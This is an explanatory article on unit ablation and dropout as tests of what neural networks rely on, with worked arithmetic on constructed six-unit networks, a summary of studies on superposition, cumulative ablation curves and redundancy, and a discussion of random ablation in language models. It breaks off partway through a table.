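# Random unit ablation and dropout as tests of whether a neural network relies on specific features

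## Units, features, ablation and dropout

Ablation and dropout both switch off parts of an artificial neural network. In ablation, an experimenter switches off parts of a trained network and records how much worse its predictions become. In dropout, the training program switches off parts at random while the network is still learning, to try to reduce its mistakes on new data. Researchers cite both when they discuss whether a network relies on particular features of its input, such as the snow in a photograph of a ski resort. The two use nearly the same arithmetic, but they provide evidence on different questions.

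### From activities to a prediction

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, and on any given input each unit holds a number, its activity. To compute it, a unit multiplies the activity of every unit in the layer below by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + b

The unit then passes z through a fixed function f, and the result, y = f(z), is its activity. A common choice of f is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases. A program compares the network's prediction on a training example with the right answer, calculates how the error would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

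Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 input values. It has two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and an output layer with one unit for each of the ten digits. The output units produce raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The network predicts the digit with the highest probability. Its accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly, was 94.6%.

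Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a layer slides a small set of weights across the picture to produce a grid of activities called a feature map or channel. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, count a whole feature map as one unit, so "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a channel.

A language model ends in the same way as the digit classifier but has far more outputs, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Softmax converts these logits into the probability of each possible next token. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the transformer, the usual design, as keeping a running list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information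 between positions, and the multilayer perceptron contains ordinary units like those of the digit classifier.

### Units, directions and features

The activities of a layer's units are a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, with one coefficient per unit. Multiplying each unit's activity by its coefficient and adding the results measures how far the layer's activity extends along that direction. The simplest direction is a single unit, with a coefficient of 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others.

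A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". Defining it as a property that people understand could exclude chemistry that nobody has yet described but that a protein-folding network might pick up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tentatively chose a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Zhao describes units as coordinates that come with the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables a network uses. An experimenter can look up a unit but has to argue that a given unit or direction carries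 a particular feature.

Sometimes a single unit matches a feature fairly directly. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. Although its training data had no object labels, unit 150 of the last convolutional layer was much more active on airplanes than on other things. On a separate image collection, a threshold on that unit's activity distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

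The match is looser than the phrase "airplane detector" suggests. Bau and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the image area where the unit is highly active and an airplane is present by the area where either is the case. Unit 150 scored 9.0%, and they listed matches with scores as low as 4%. Some concepts, including airplanes, matched more than one unit in the same layer, so even in this favourable case the feature was not confined to a single unit.

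### Superposition

Conversely, a unit may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to one clean feature. They attribute this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

They demonstrated it in networks built for the purpose. One had to compress five features of unequal importance into a two-dimensional hidden layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

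The pentagon is worth working through, because it shows what switching off a unit can do. Let the two dimensions be two units, and let feature 1 point along unit 1. The five directions are then roughly (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Feature 1 sits in unit 1 alone. The other four each spread over both units, and unit 1 carries a share of all five. If the strength of feature i is xᵢ and its direction is wᵢ, the reading along that direction is

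reading of feature i = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over the other features j

The sum is called interference. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings for its two neighbours on the pentagon are 0.31 instead of 0, and those for the two far corners are −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. Interference causes errors when several features are present at once, which is rare if each is usually absent, so superposition is worthwhile only for sparse features.

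Setting unit 1 to zero removes feature 1. When the other features are each present at strength 1, the reading of each neighbour falls from 1 to 0.90, and the reading of each far feature falls from 1 to 0.35. Switching off one unit therefore damages five features by unequal amounts, and switching off either unit alone would not remove feature 3 while sparing the rest.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a counting argument in favour of generalising. If a network has many more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. But the argument assumes that real networks have that many features. The same paper cites recent evidence that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, in which case removing one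 direction would miss part of them.

### Ablation

Ablation means replacing the activity of a unit or direction in a trained network with a value that carries no information about the current input, without changing the weights. The experimenter runs the network up to the chosen layer, replaces the activity, lets the later layers compute from the altered values, and records the prediction. The experimenter then repeats this for other inputs, ablating the same unit each time. Zero is the simplest replacement, but the experimenter can also use the unit's average activity or its activity on another input.

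Suppose three units have activities 2, 4 and 1 and feed a unit in the next layer through weights 1, 0.5 and −1, with no bias. That unit receives

z = 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 3

If the experimenter sets the second activity to zero, z falls from 3 to 1, and all later computation uses the new value. The weight of 0.5 is unchanged, but it now multiplies zero.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) formally require that the ablated model differ from the original only in the value of the ablated component, and that this value be statistically independent of the input. Within those limits, laboratories implement ablation differently. Morcos and colleagues clamp a unit's activity to a fixed value and stress that they do not change the weights. Meyes and colleagues set all of a unit's incoming weights to zero. In their digit classifier, this has the same effect as clamping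 the unit's activity to zero, because the network has no biases, so z is zero and ReLU returns zero. In a network with biases, zeroing only the weights would leave the unit's activity constant, and in their larger network they zeroed the biases as well.

The effect of an ablation is a difference between two measurements on the same network:

effect = performance intact − performance ablated

For example, Bau and colleagues set the four units (out of 512) that mattered most for recognising ski resorts to zero, without retraining. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, an effect of 17.4 percentage points on a test where guessing gives 50%. The effect can also be negative. When Meyes and colleagues ablated unit 3 in the first hidden layer of the digit classifier, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points. Some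 studies measure performance by something other than accuracy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, tracks the logit of the model's most likely token. When the measure is a loss, an error score for which lower is better, the subtraction must be reversed, so Li and Janson define their gap as ablated minus intact.

The size of an ablation's effect measures reliance, meaning how much the network's correct predictions depend on the ablated part. In targeted ablation the experimenter picks units that they believe carry some feature, while in random ablation the units are chosen at random.

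In machine-learning papers, "ablation" often has another meaning. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) points out that an "ablation study" usually changes a network's design, mostly before training, to show that a new component is useful. The two kinds of experiment can give very different impressions of the same component. DETR, a network that finds objects in images, lost 3.9 points of average precision when its designers removed all of its encoder blocks before training. Hütten and colleagues instead took the finished network and zeroed a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention, and the score for how well its boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points. The two scores are on different scales, so the drops can't be compared directly, but a larger drop in the finished network would be expected, because it has no chance to learn other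 ways to do the job, as a network trained without the part can.

Removing units to learn what they do goes back to the pruning work of the 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) rated the relevance of each unit, partly to understand the network and partly to trim it. The older precedent is the lesion study in neuroscience, where losing an ability after damage to a brain region is evidence that the region contributed to that ability.

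### Dropout

Dropout is a training method. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, proposed it against overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidents of its training data, and they expected it to work by keeping units from depending on particular partners. For each unit j in a layer the program tosses a weighted coin, and the result rⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The full set of results is the mask. The next layer then computes from the masked activities:

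rⱼ ~ Bernoulli(p)

ỹⱼ = rⱼ × yⱼ

z = w₁ỹ₁ + w₂ỹ₂ + … + wₙỹₙ + b

y = f(z), the activity of the unit in the next layer

In this notation, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate that most people quote today is 1 − p. Srivastava and colleagues found that dropping about half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs often worked best.

If the mask for the earlier three units, with activities 2, 4 and 1, is 1, 0, 1, then z is 1, as it was when the experimenter ablated the second unit. In dropout, however, the program then compares the prediction with the right answer and sends the gradient back through the surviving units only. For this example, the second unit's weight of 0.5 gets a gradient of zero, while the weights from the first and third units shift to improve the prediction without the second. The next training example draws a new mask. A layer or network with n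 units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so even the 30 hidden units of the digit classifier would give about a billion thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights and almost none of them ever drawn twice.

At test time dropout is off and every unit is present. Each unit in the next layer would then receive more input than it did in training, so Srivastava and colleagues multiply the weights by the probability of being kept:

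W_test = p × W

With p = 0.5 the weights in the example become 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5, and z is 1.5, which is also the average of z over all eight possible masks. The values no longer match after the ReLU. It sets the one negative z to zero, so its average output over the eight masks is 1.625, while the scaled network gives 1.5. Srivastava and colleagues say that the scaling approximates averaging the thinned networks and works well in practice. Much current software instead divides the surviving activities by p during training and leaves the weights unchanged afterwards, which keeps the expected input the same.

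People report dropout results as the error of the trained network with all its units present, which doesn't measure the effect of removing a unit. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues report an error of 1.60% for a standard network and 1.35% for one trained with dropout. The dropout network was also larger, with three layers of 1,024 units rather than two of 800, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

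| | Ablation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| When applied | After training, while the network makes predictions | During training; off at test time |
| Do the weights adapt? | No, they stay fixed | Yes, throughout training |
| Is the choice of units random? | In random ablation, yes; in targeted ablation, the experimenter chooses | Always, with a new draw for each training example |
| What is reported | Performance intact minus performance ablated, for one network | Performance of the finished network with all units present, usually beside that of a network trained without dropout |

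## What dropout, random ablation and targeted ablation each measure

Targeted ablation switches off chosen units to test whether a trained network uses a particular feature, such as the bed in a photograph of a bedroom. Random ablation tests how widely a network spreads its reliance across units. If performance collapses when a few random units are removed, the network depends on most of its units, whereas if performance barely changes, many units are unused or redundant. Dropout tests whether training can find weights that still work when random units are missing, so it evaluates a training method rather than a particular trained network.

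A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. An example with six units is enough to show it.

### A constructed example

The networks in this example are constructed, not trained, and have whole-number weights to keep the arithmetic easy. Each has six units that feed a single weighted sum, and on one photograph of a bedroom all six units have an activity of 1. The network gives the correct answer, "bedroom", if the sum is above 0.

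In network A, units 1 and 2 both detect the bed and have a weight of 2 each. Unit 3 detects a lamp and has a weight of 1. Unit 4 responds to something that counts against a bedroom, perhaps a desk, and has a weight of −1. Units 5 and 6 have a weight of 0, so their activity makes no difference. The bias is −1.5, and the intact network gives

sum = 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = 2.5

Because every activity is 1, setting a unit to zero subtracts its weight from the sum. Ablating one bed unit lowers the sum to 0.5, ablating the lamp unit lowers it to 1.5, and ablating the opposing unit raises it to 3.5. No single ablation changes the answer, so an experimenter who ablated one unit at a time and recorded only whether the answer was right would conclude that none of the units matters.

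Three of the 15 possible two-unit ablations make the answer wrong. One removes both bed units and leaves a sum of −1.5. The other two remove one bed unit and the lamp unit, leaving a sum of −0.5. The effects on the sum add up exactly, but the answer changes only when the sum falls to 0 or below, so two ablations that are harmless separately can make the answer wrong together. Similarly, Meyes and colleagues found that ablating some pairs of units in trained classifiers reduced performance more than the two single ablations combined. A threshold at the output is one possible reason, though effects can also interact elsewhere in a network with several layers.

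To test whether network A uses the bed, the experimenter has to ablate units 1 and 2 together. The answer becomes wrong, so the network relies on the bed for this photograph. Ablating unit 1 alone would have missed this, because unit 2 carries the same information. In a real network, later layers also make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a real bed unit in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The unit was in the last convolutional layer and was most active on beds. Setting its weights and bias to zero reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. So a single unit mattered in AlexNet, unlike in network A, although other units may also have carried information about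 beds.

### Random losses

Random ablation removes units regardless of what they detect. Network A's answer survives the loss of any single unit, of 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and of 12 of the 20 possible triples.

An experimenter can also drop each unit independently with some probability, as dropout does. Suppose the probability is 1/3 and the surviving activities keep their values, with no rescaling. Whether the answer survives depends mainly on the bed units:

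- Both survive in 4/9 of cases, and the answer is then always correct.
- Exactly one survives in another 4/9. The answer is then correct unless the lamp unit is missing and the opposing unit is present, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.
- Neither survives in the remaining 1/9, and the answer is always wrong.

The share of correct answers is therefore

4/9 + 4/9 × 7/9 = 64/81, or 79%

This figure describes how the network as a whole copes with random damage. It contains no information about beds or lamps.

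### What training with dropout could change

Network B illustrates what dropout training might produce. Four of its units detect the bed and have a weight of 1 each, and the other two have a weight of 0. The bias is still −1.5, so the intact sum is again 2.5 and the two networks classify this photograph with equal confidence.

A common loss for a yes-or-no answer is ln(1 + e^(−sum)), which is small when the sum is large and positive. It is 0.08 for both networks, so ordinary training would give no reason to move from A to B. Dropout training instead uses the loss under random masks. With a dropout rate of 1/3, and with the surviving activities multiplied by 1.5 as in current software, the average loss over all masks is 0.33 for A and 0.17 for B. The average sum under these masks is 2.5 in both networks, but it varies more from mask to mask in A, because removing a unit of weight 2 lowers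 the sum more than removing a unit of weight 1. A drop in the sum raises the loss more than an equal rise lowers it, so dropout training would favour B. This calculation is for one photograph. Real training has to find one set of weights that works for a whole collection, and it may not end up anywhere near B.

The table gives the number of ways to remove units that leave the answer correct.

| Units removed | Network A | Network B |
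|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 4 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| 5 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Removing any two units leaves B's answer unchanged. Removing three changes it for four of the 20 possible triples, compared with eight of 20 in A. Under the random masks of the previous calculation, B is correct whenever at least two of its four bed units survive, which happens 89% of the time (72/81). B is more robust than A to losing up to three units. It does slightly worse than A when four or five are removed, because A can give the correct answer with one bed unit and B needs two.

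Ablating units 1 and 2 in A, or all four bed units in B, removes the bed and lowers the sum from 2.5 to −1.5, so each network gives the wrong answer. B is more robust to losing units but no less dependent on the bed. If anything, the bed matters more in B, which has no lamp unit to provide other evidence.

Suppose B's four units with weight 1 instead detected a bed, a lamp, a pillow and a curtain. The weights have not changed, so the 89% and every number in B's column of the table stay the same. But the experimenter can now ablate the bed unit and still get a sum of 1.5 and a correct answer. Ablating the bed feature therefore distinguishes a network that has four copies of one feature from a network that has four different features, while random ablation and a good score under dropout can't.

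Training with dropout could in principle lead to either. Srivastava and colleagues expected it not to produce simple copies of units, which they considered a poor solution, just as repeating a message is a poor way to get it through a noisy channel. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network with spare capacity could become robust to dropout by copying units, but would make only as many copies as the dropout rate required. Network B is an example, since its copies help when a few units are lost but not when more are. Measurements on real networks show that dropout changes how units share information. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that it scattered information about classes across a layer. These measurements concern units, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the network also comes to depend on different features.

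### Dropout masks on a finished network

Dropout applied after training can refer to two different experiments, which *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) calls embedded and injected dropout. With embedded dropout, the masks are also active during training, whereas with injected dropout the experimenter adds them to a network already trained without dropout. The dropout rate therefore affects the network's weights only with embedded dropout.

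Injected dropout is random ablation, since the weights stay fixed and units are set to zero at random. The 64/81 for network A, which came from dropping each unit with probability 1/3, could be described as the result of either procedure. The two are usually run slightly differently. A dropout layer draws a new mask for each photograph, whereas an ablation experiment normally keeps the same units off for the whole test set, but the accuracy is the same when averaged over enough masks. A dropout layer in current software also multiplies the surviving activities, here by 1.5. This rescaling doesn't change any answer in networks A and B, but it could in a deeper network, so anyone who reports such a test should state whether the layer rescales.

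Embedded dropout changes the network under test, as in the move from A to B. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, make the same distinction between dropout and lesions, their word for ablations. An experimenter who tests B with random masks learns that B is robust but learns nothing about A. Ledda and colleagues argue that, as the dropout rate rises, predictions should get worse quickly in a network trained without dropout, leaving only a narrow range of usable rates, and more slowly in one trained with it.

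Testing how dropout training changes what a network relies on requires at least two networks, one trained with dropout and one without, and the same ablations on both after training. Their test errors alone don't show what either network relies on.

Most people who apply random masks to a trained network do so to estimate its uncertainty, rather than to test whether it relies on specific features. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the usual procedure, Monte Carlo dropout, which trains a network with dropout and then runs the same input through it many times with different random masks. The spread of the predictions is the uncertainty estimate. If the predictions agree across masks, the user can treat the network as more confident. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents this heuristic as an exception to the normal practice of switching dropout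 off at test time.

Averaging the predictions over random masks can also replace the weight scaling that Srivastava and colleagues use at test time. On handwritten digits, they found that averaging over about 50 masks was as accurate as using the scaled network, and that more masks helped only slightly. This average does not measure the effect of random ablation. In network A without rescaling, the average sum over all masks is 1.17, which gives a correct answer, although 21% of the individual masks give a wrong one. A researcher who wants to measure reliance has to score each mask separately and then average the scores, because averaging the predictions first hides these failures.

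### From random masks back to particular units

Scoring the masks separately also lets the experimenter check which units were missing when the network failed. Network A answers correctly under 93% of the masks that keep unit 1 and 52% of those that drop it. This 41-point difference is large for a unit whose ablation alone changes nothing. Unit 2 duplicates unit 1, but the random masks also remove some of this backup, so they show that unit 1 matters. The lamp unit's difference is 30 points, and the opposing unit's is −15 because the network does better without it.

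Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention layer in a transformer. They zero a random set of heads, measure accuracy on a task such as arithmetic, and repeat with other random sets. They then use regression to estimate how much each head contributes. In one version, each head has the same independent chance of being off, as in a dropout mask. They found a second version more stable, in which every head is off about equally often. Because the method assumes that only a few heads matter for a task, it needs up to 50 times fewer runs than ablating every head in turn, with comparable accuracy.

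They then used targeted ablation to test the heads they had found with random masks. Zeroing as few as five reduced performance on the task by up to 60%, while performance on unrelated tasks mostly held up. The regression assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up, and it treats any interaction as noise. This could cause errors in Network A, whose answer depends on combinations of units. The regression would still rank the bed units first, but the sizes of its estimates would depend on how many units each mask removes. Bair and colleagues also report that the heads were necessary but not sufficient, because a model that kept them but had most of the others turned off did poorly.

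Zhou and colleagues tested targeted ablation by removing units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy fell by an average of about 28 points per class after five units and more than 40 after ten, whereas removing random units made a negligible difference. The gap shows that information about a class is concentrated in a few units, because otherwise removing ten could not do so much harm. But the search selects harmful units by design, so a large gap is expected and is little evidence about whether any particular feature, such as the bed, is responsible. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) partly guards against this problem by choosing heads on one half of the data and measuring their effect on the other.

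## Measuring overall reliance with random ablation

Cumulative random ablation switches off a growing share of a network's units in random order and measures how far performance falls. Morcos and colleagues used it to show that networks which memorise their training data are more easily damaged than networks which learn a general pattern.

### The procedure

The experimenter takes a trained network and follows these steps:

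1. Choose which units to include, for example every hidden unit or only the feature maps in the last few layers.
2. Put those units in a random order.
3. Measure the intact network's accuracy on a fixed set of examples.
4. Set the first few units in the order to zero for all the examples, and measure accuracy again.
5. Ablate the next few units as well, keeping the earlier ones off, and continue until every chosen unit is off.
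6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random orders, and average the accuracy at each stage.
7. Plot the average accuracy against the share of units ablated. This is the cumulative ablation curve.

A single ablation order can mislead because some units affect accuracy much more than others. In the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues trained, ablating unit 12 of the first hidden layer reduced accuracy by 44.5 points, while ablating unit 6 reduced it by 1.4. The accuracy curve would therefore drop sharply at the first step if unit 12 came first, but barely at all if unit 6 did. Averaging over many random orders removes this effect. The first k units of a random order are a random set of k units, so the averaged curve at k approaches the average accuracy over all sets of that size.

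For the constructed networks A and B, the earlier table of surviving answers already covers every possible set, so it gives their curves exactly.

The area under the curve condenses it into one number. If Pₖ is the average performance with k of n units ablated, then

area = (P₀/2 + P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ/2) / n

A larger area means that performance lasts longer as units are removed. The area is (0.5 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.47 + 0.33 + 0) / 6 for network A and (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 6 for network B, both about 0.62. The two curves differ despite having the same area, so the curve is worth reporting as well.

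Some researchers ablate units in a ranked order instead of a random one. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) ranks the units of a layer by how active they are on a chosen set of images, then ablates them once from most to least active and once in reverse. The gap between the two resulting curves depends on whether the most active units matter most, whereas a random order does not favour any kind of unit.

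### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues built on the observation that a large network can learn a set of images perfectly even when the labels are wrong. They shuffled the labels of some of the training images, which kept the number of images per class the same but broke the link between image and label. A network can only get the shuffled images right by memorising them one by one.

Memorising images should take up more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern, since the network has to store something separate about each image. More of its units would then be in use, so a randomly chosen unit would be more likely to matter. This assumes that the memorised images take up a fair share of the network's capacity, which they might not in a network far larger than its task requires.

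The experiment used three networks:

- a network with two hidden layers of 512 units each, trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits;
- an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes;
- a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Morcos and colleagues ablated all the hidden units of the first network, but only the feature maps in the last three layers of the other two. In the CIFAR-10 network, those layers hold 1,536 feature maps, far too many to try every combination, so the researchers averaged over 10 random orders. They set ablated units to zero after finding that replacing them with their average activity harmed performance more.

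The experiment measured accuracy on the training images because a network trained on shuffled labels has no general rule to apply to new ones, so its test accuracy would be poor even before ablation. On the training images, all the networks started near 100% and fell to the level of guessing once every chosen unit was off, so the curves could be compared from a common starting point. A limitation of this choice is that the curves show how well a network retains what it learned, not how well it handles new data.

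In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Networks trained with a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always have steeper curves, so steepness is only a rough guide to how much a network has memorised.

### Predicting performance on new data

Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so the result might not carry over to ordinary training. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks of the same design on the unaltered CIFAR-10 dataset. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. The five that generalised best were more robust to random ablation than the five that generalised worst.

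Across all 200 networks, those with a larger area tended to generalise better, but they formed distinct clusters instead of a smooth line. Morcos and colleagues thought the jump between clusters might come from the kinds of solution the training procedure happens to reach. They also saw the same relationship within clusters, so the jump is less likely to account for the whole result.

They then asked whether the area could replace a held-out test set when choosing training settings. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update). The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

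The area was less precise for picking a single winner than that correlation suggests. When they drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was the best of the 48 only 13% of the time, among the best five 83% of the time, and among the best ten 98% of the time. Picking at random would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. The chosen network's test accuracy was on average only 1 percentage point below the best, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

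As a network learned MNIST, the area also began to drop when the error on new digits stopped following the error on the training digits, so a researcher might use it to decide when to stop training. Morcos and colleagues described both uses as proofs of principle on simple datasets and said that harder datasets needed more work. Their training and test images came from the same source, so the results don't show whether the area predicts performance on a different kind of image.

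*AL2* (2020) proposes a training penalty on a layer's activities and reuses the area to evaluate it. Networks trained with the penalty had larger areas, which the paper takes as support for better generalisation. But in one comparison, two networks trained with dropout performed similarly at the stage of training examined, and the one trained with the penalty still had a larger area. So a larger area alone isn't proof of better predictions.

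These correlations don't show that spreading reliance across units causes a network to generalise. Something else, such as how simple a pattern the network has learned, could cause both the spread and the generalisation.

### Random directions

Ablating units tests only the directions that line up with single units, and a network could be robust along those but fragile along others. Morcos and colleagues therefore added random noise to every unit at once, which pushes the layer's activity in a random direction. They used Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, scaled it to how much each unit normally varies, and gradually increased its size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy sooner. Noise blurs the information in a direction, whereas ablation removes it, but the agreement between the two tests suggests that the memorisation result doesn't depend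 on using units as the axes.

Zhou and colleagues compared ablating single units with ablating random directions. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to a layer's activities and set one coordinate of the result to zero. Ablating a real unit did more damage, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. Individual classes depended more clearly on particular units, an effect that is averaged out in an overall accuracy curve.

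### Reading a steep curve

Morcos and colleagues describe a steep curve as reliance on "single directions", which could suggest a few vital units. A simple calculation shows that it usually means the opposite. Suppose a network works only as long as c particular units all survive. If the experimenter ablates a share f of a large number of units, the chance that all c are still there is about

(1 − f)ᶜ, which gives an area of 1/(c + 1)

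If the network instead works as long as any one of c copies survives, the chance is

1 − fᶜ, which gives an area of c/(c + 1)

| What the network needs | Chance it still works with half the units off | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One particular unit | 50% | 0.50 |
| All of ten particular units | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Any one of ten copies | 99.9% | 0.91 |

A steep curve means that the network depends on many units at once, which fits the idea that memorising fills up its capacity. If the network depends on a single vital unit, the curve averaged over random orders is only a straight line, because that unit is equally likely to be removed at any point.

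The averaged curve can also hide what happens in each ablation order. If a network has one vital unit, accuracy in any single order stays level until that unit is ablated, then collapses. If each of 1,000 units is solely responsible for 0.1% of the images, accuracy declines steadily in every order. Both networks have the same average curve, so a plot should also show the spread between orders, which distinguishes them.

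### Reading a flat curve

If a curve stays flat while the experimenter removes the first few percent of units, the network may have many unused units or many copied ones. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two by calling a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the network's output, and redundant if other units in the same layer can reproduce its activity as a weighted sum.

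Redundant units don't guarantee a flat ablation curve, because removing one can still change the output substantially. Suppose a unit has an activity of 1 and feeds the output through a weight of 1, so it contributes 1. A wider network could have two copies of this unit with weights of 5.5 and −4.5, which together still contribute 1. Removing one copy leaves a contribution of −4.5 or 5.5, even though the remaining copy holds the same information.

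Casper and colleagues saw a similar separation in trained networks. They trained versions of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 that differed only in width and in how widely the random starting weights varied. With a narrow range of starting weights, wider networks kept more of their answers under random ablation. With a broad range, extra width improved robustness much less, although the units became more strongly correlated.

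Both kinds of unit also developed in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, and their number grew with width. A flat curve therefore does not guarantee that a network generalises. Morcos and colleagues found a relationship between the area and generalisation among networks of the same design. Comparing areas across networks of different widths would mix that relationship with the effect of width.

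A curve that stays flat until most units are gone is better evidence of backup, as long as losing all of them would ruin performance. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. They tested 500 subsets of each size. Accuracy on the training data stayed near 100% with 80 to 90% of the layer removed. About 50 of 512 units were enough in a network that sorted digits into odd and even, 100 of 512 on CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100.

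The cause here was copying, since above those sizes a weighted sum of the units in a subset could reproduce nearly the whole layer, and what it missed looked like independent random noise. More copies still helped on new images, because averaging them reduced the noise. The gap between the test error and the best achievable error shrank roughly as the inverse square root of the subset's size, so keeping four times as many units roughly halved it. A curve of training accuracy would not show this gain. The copies appeared only in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, until they made no errors on the training data.

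Even a long flat stretch does not identify the backup, however, as the two versions of network B showed.

### Random subsets for a new task

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), extended the idea to tasks that a network was not trained for. They took networks trained on ImageNet and recorded the activities of a random subset of units in the last hidden layer. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to do a new task from that subset alone. With only 20% of the 2,048 units in ResNet50's last hidden layer, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

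The table gives the share of units that could be discarded at random without accuracy falling below 90% of the full layer's. This share depended on the task.

| Network (units in the layer) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (384) | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

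Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units. A researcher testing the same ResNet50 layer could conclude that 90% of its units are spare on a pets task but only 20% on a flowers task. Spare capacity also depends on the layer's width. When they retrained ResNet50 with a last hidden layer of only eight units, the probe needed more than 90% of the layer.

Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for every subset, so each probe could adjust its weights to whichever units remained. Their figures therefore show that a random subset contains enough information for the task, but they do not measure reliance as an ablation would. Doimo and colleagues left the weights alone and showed that the trained network could still use the remaining units.

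### Language models

Recent random ablations of language models cover only the start of the ablation curve, but they show how poorly a random sample can represent rare, important units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set 10, 100 or 1,000 random neurons to zero in small models and repeated each test 100 times. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 18 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 18 equally likely tokens.

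| Model | Intact | 10 neurons off | 100 off | 1,000 off (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.5 ± 0.3 |
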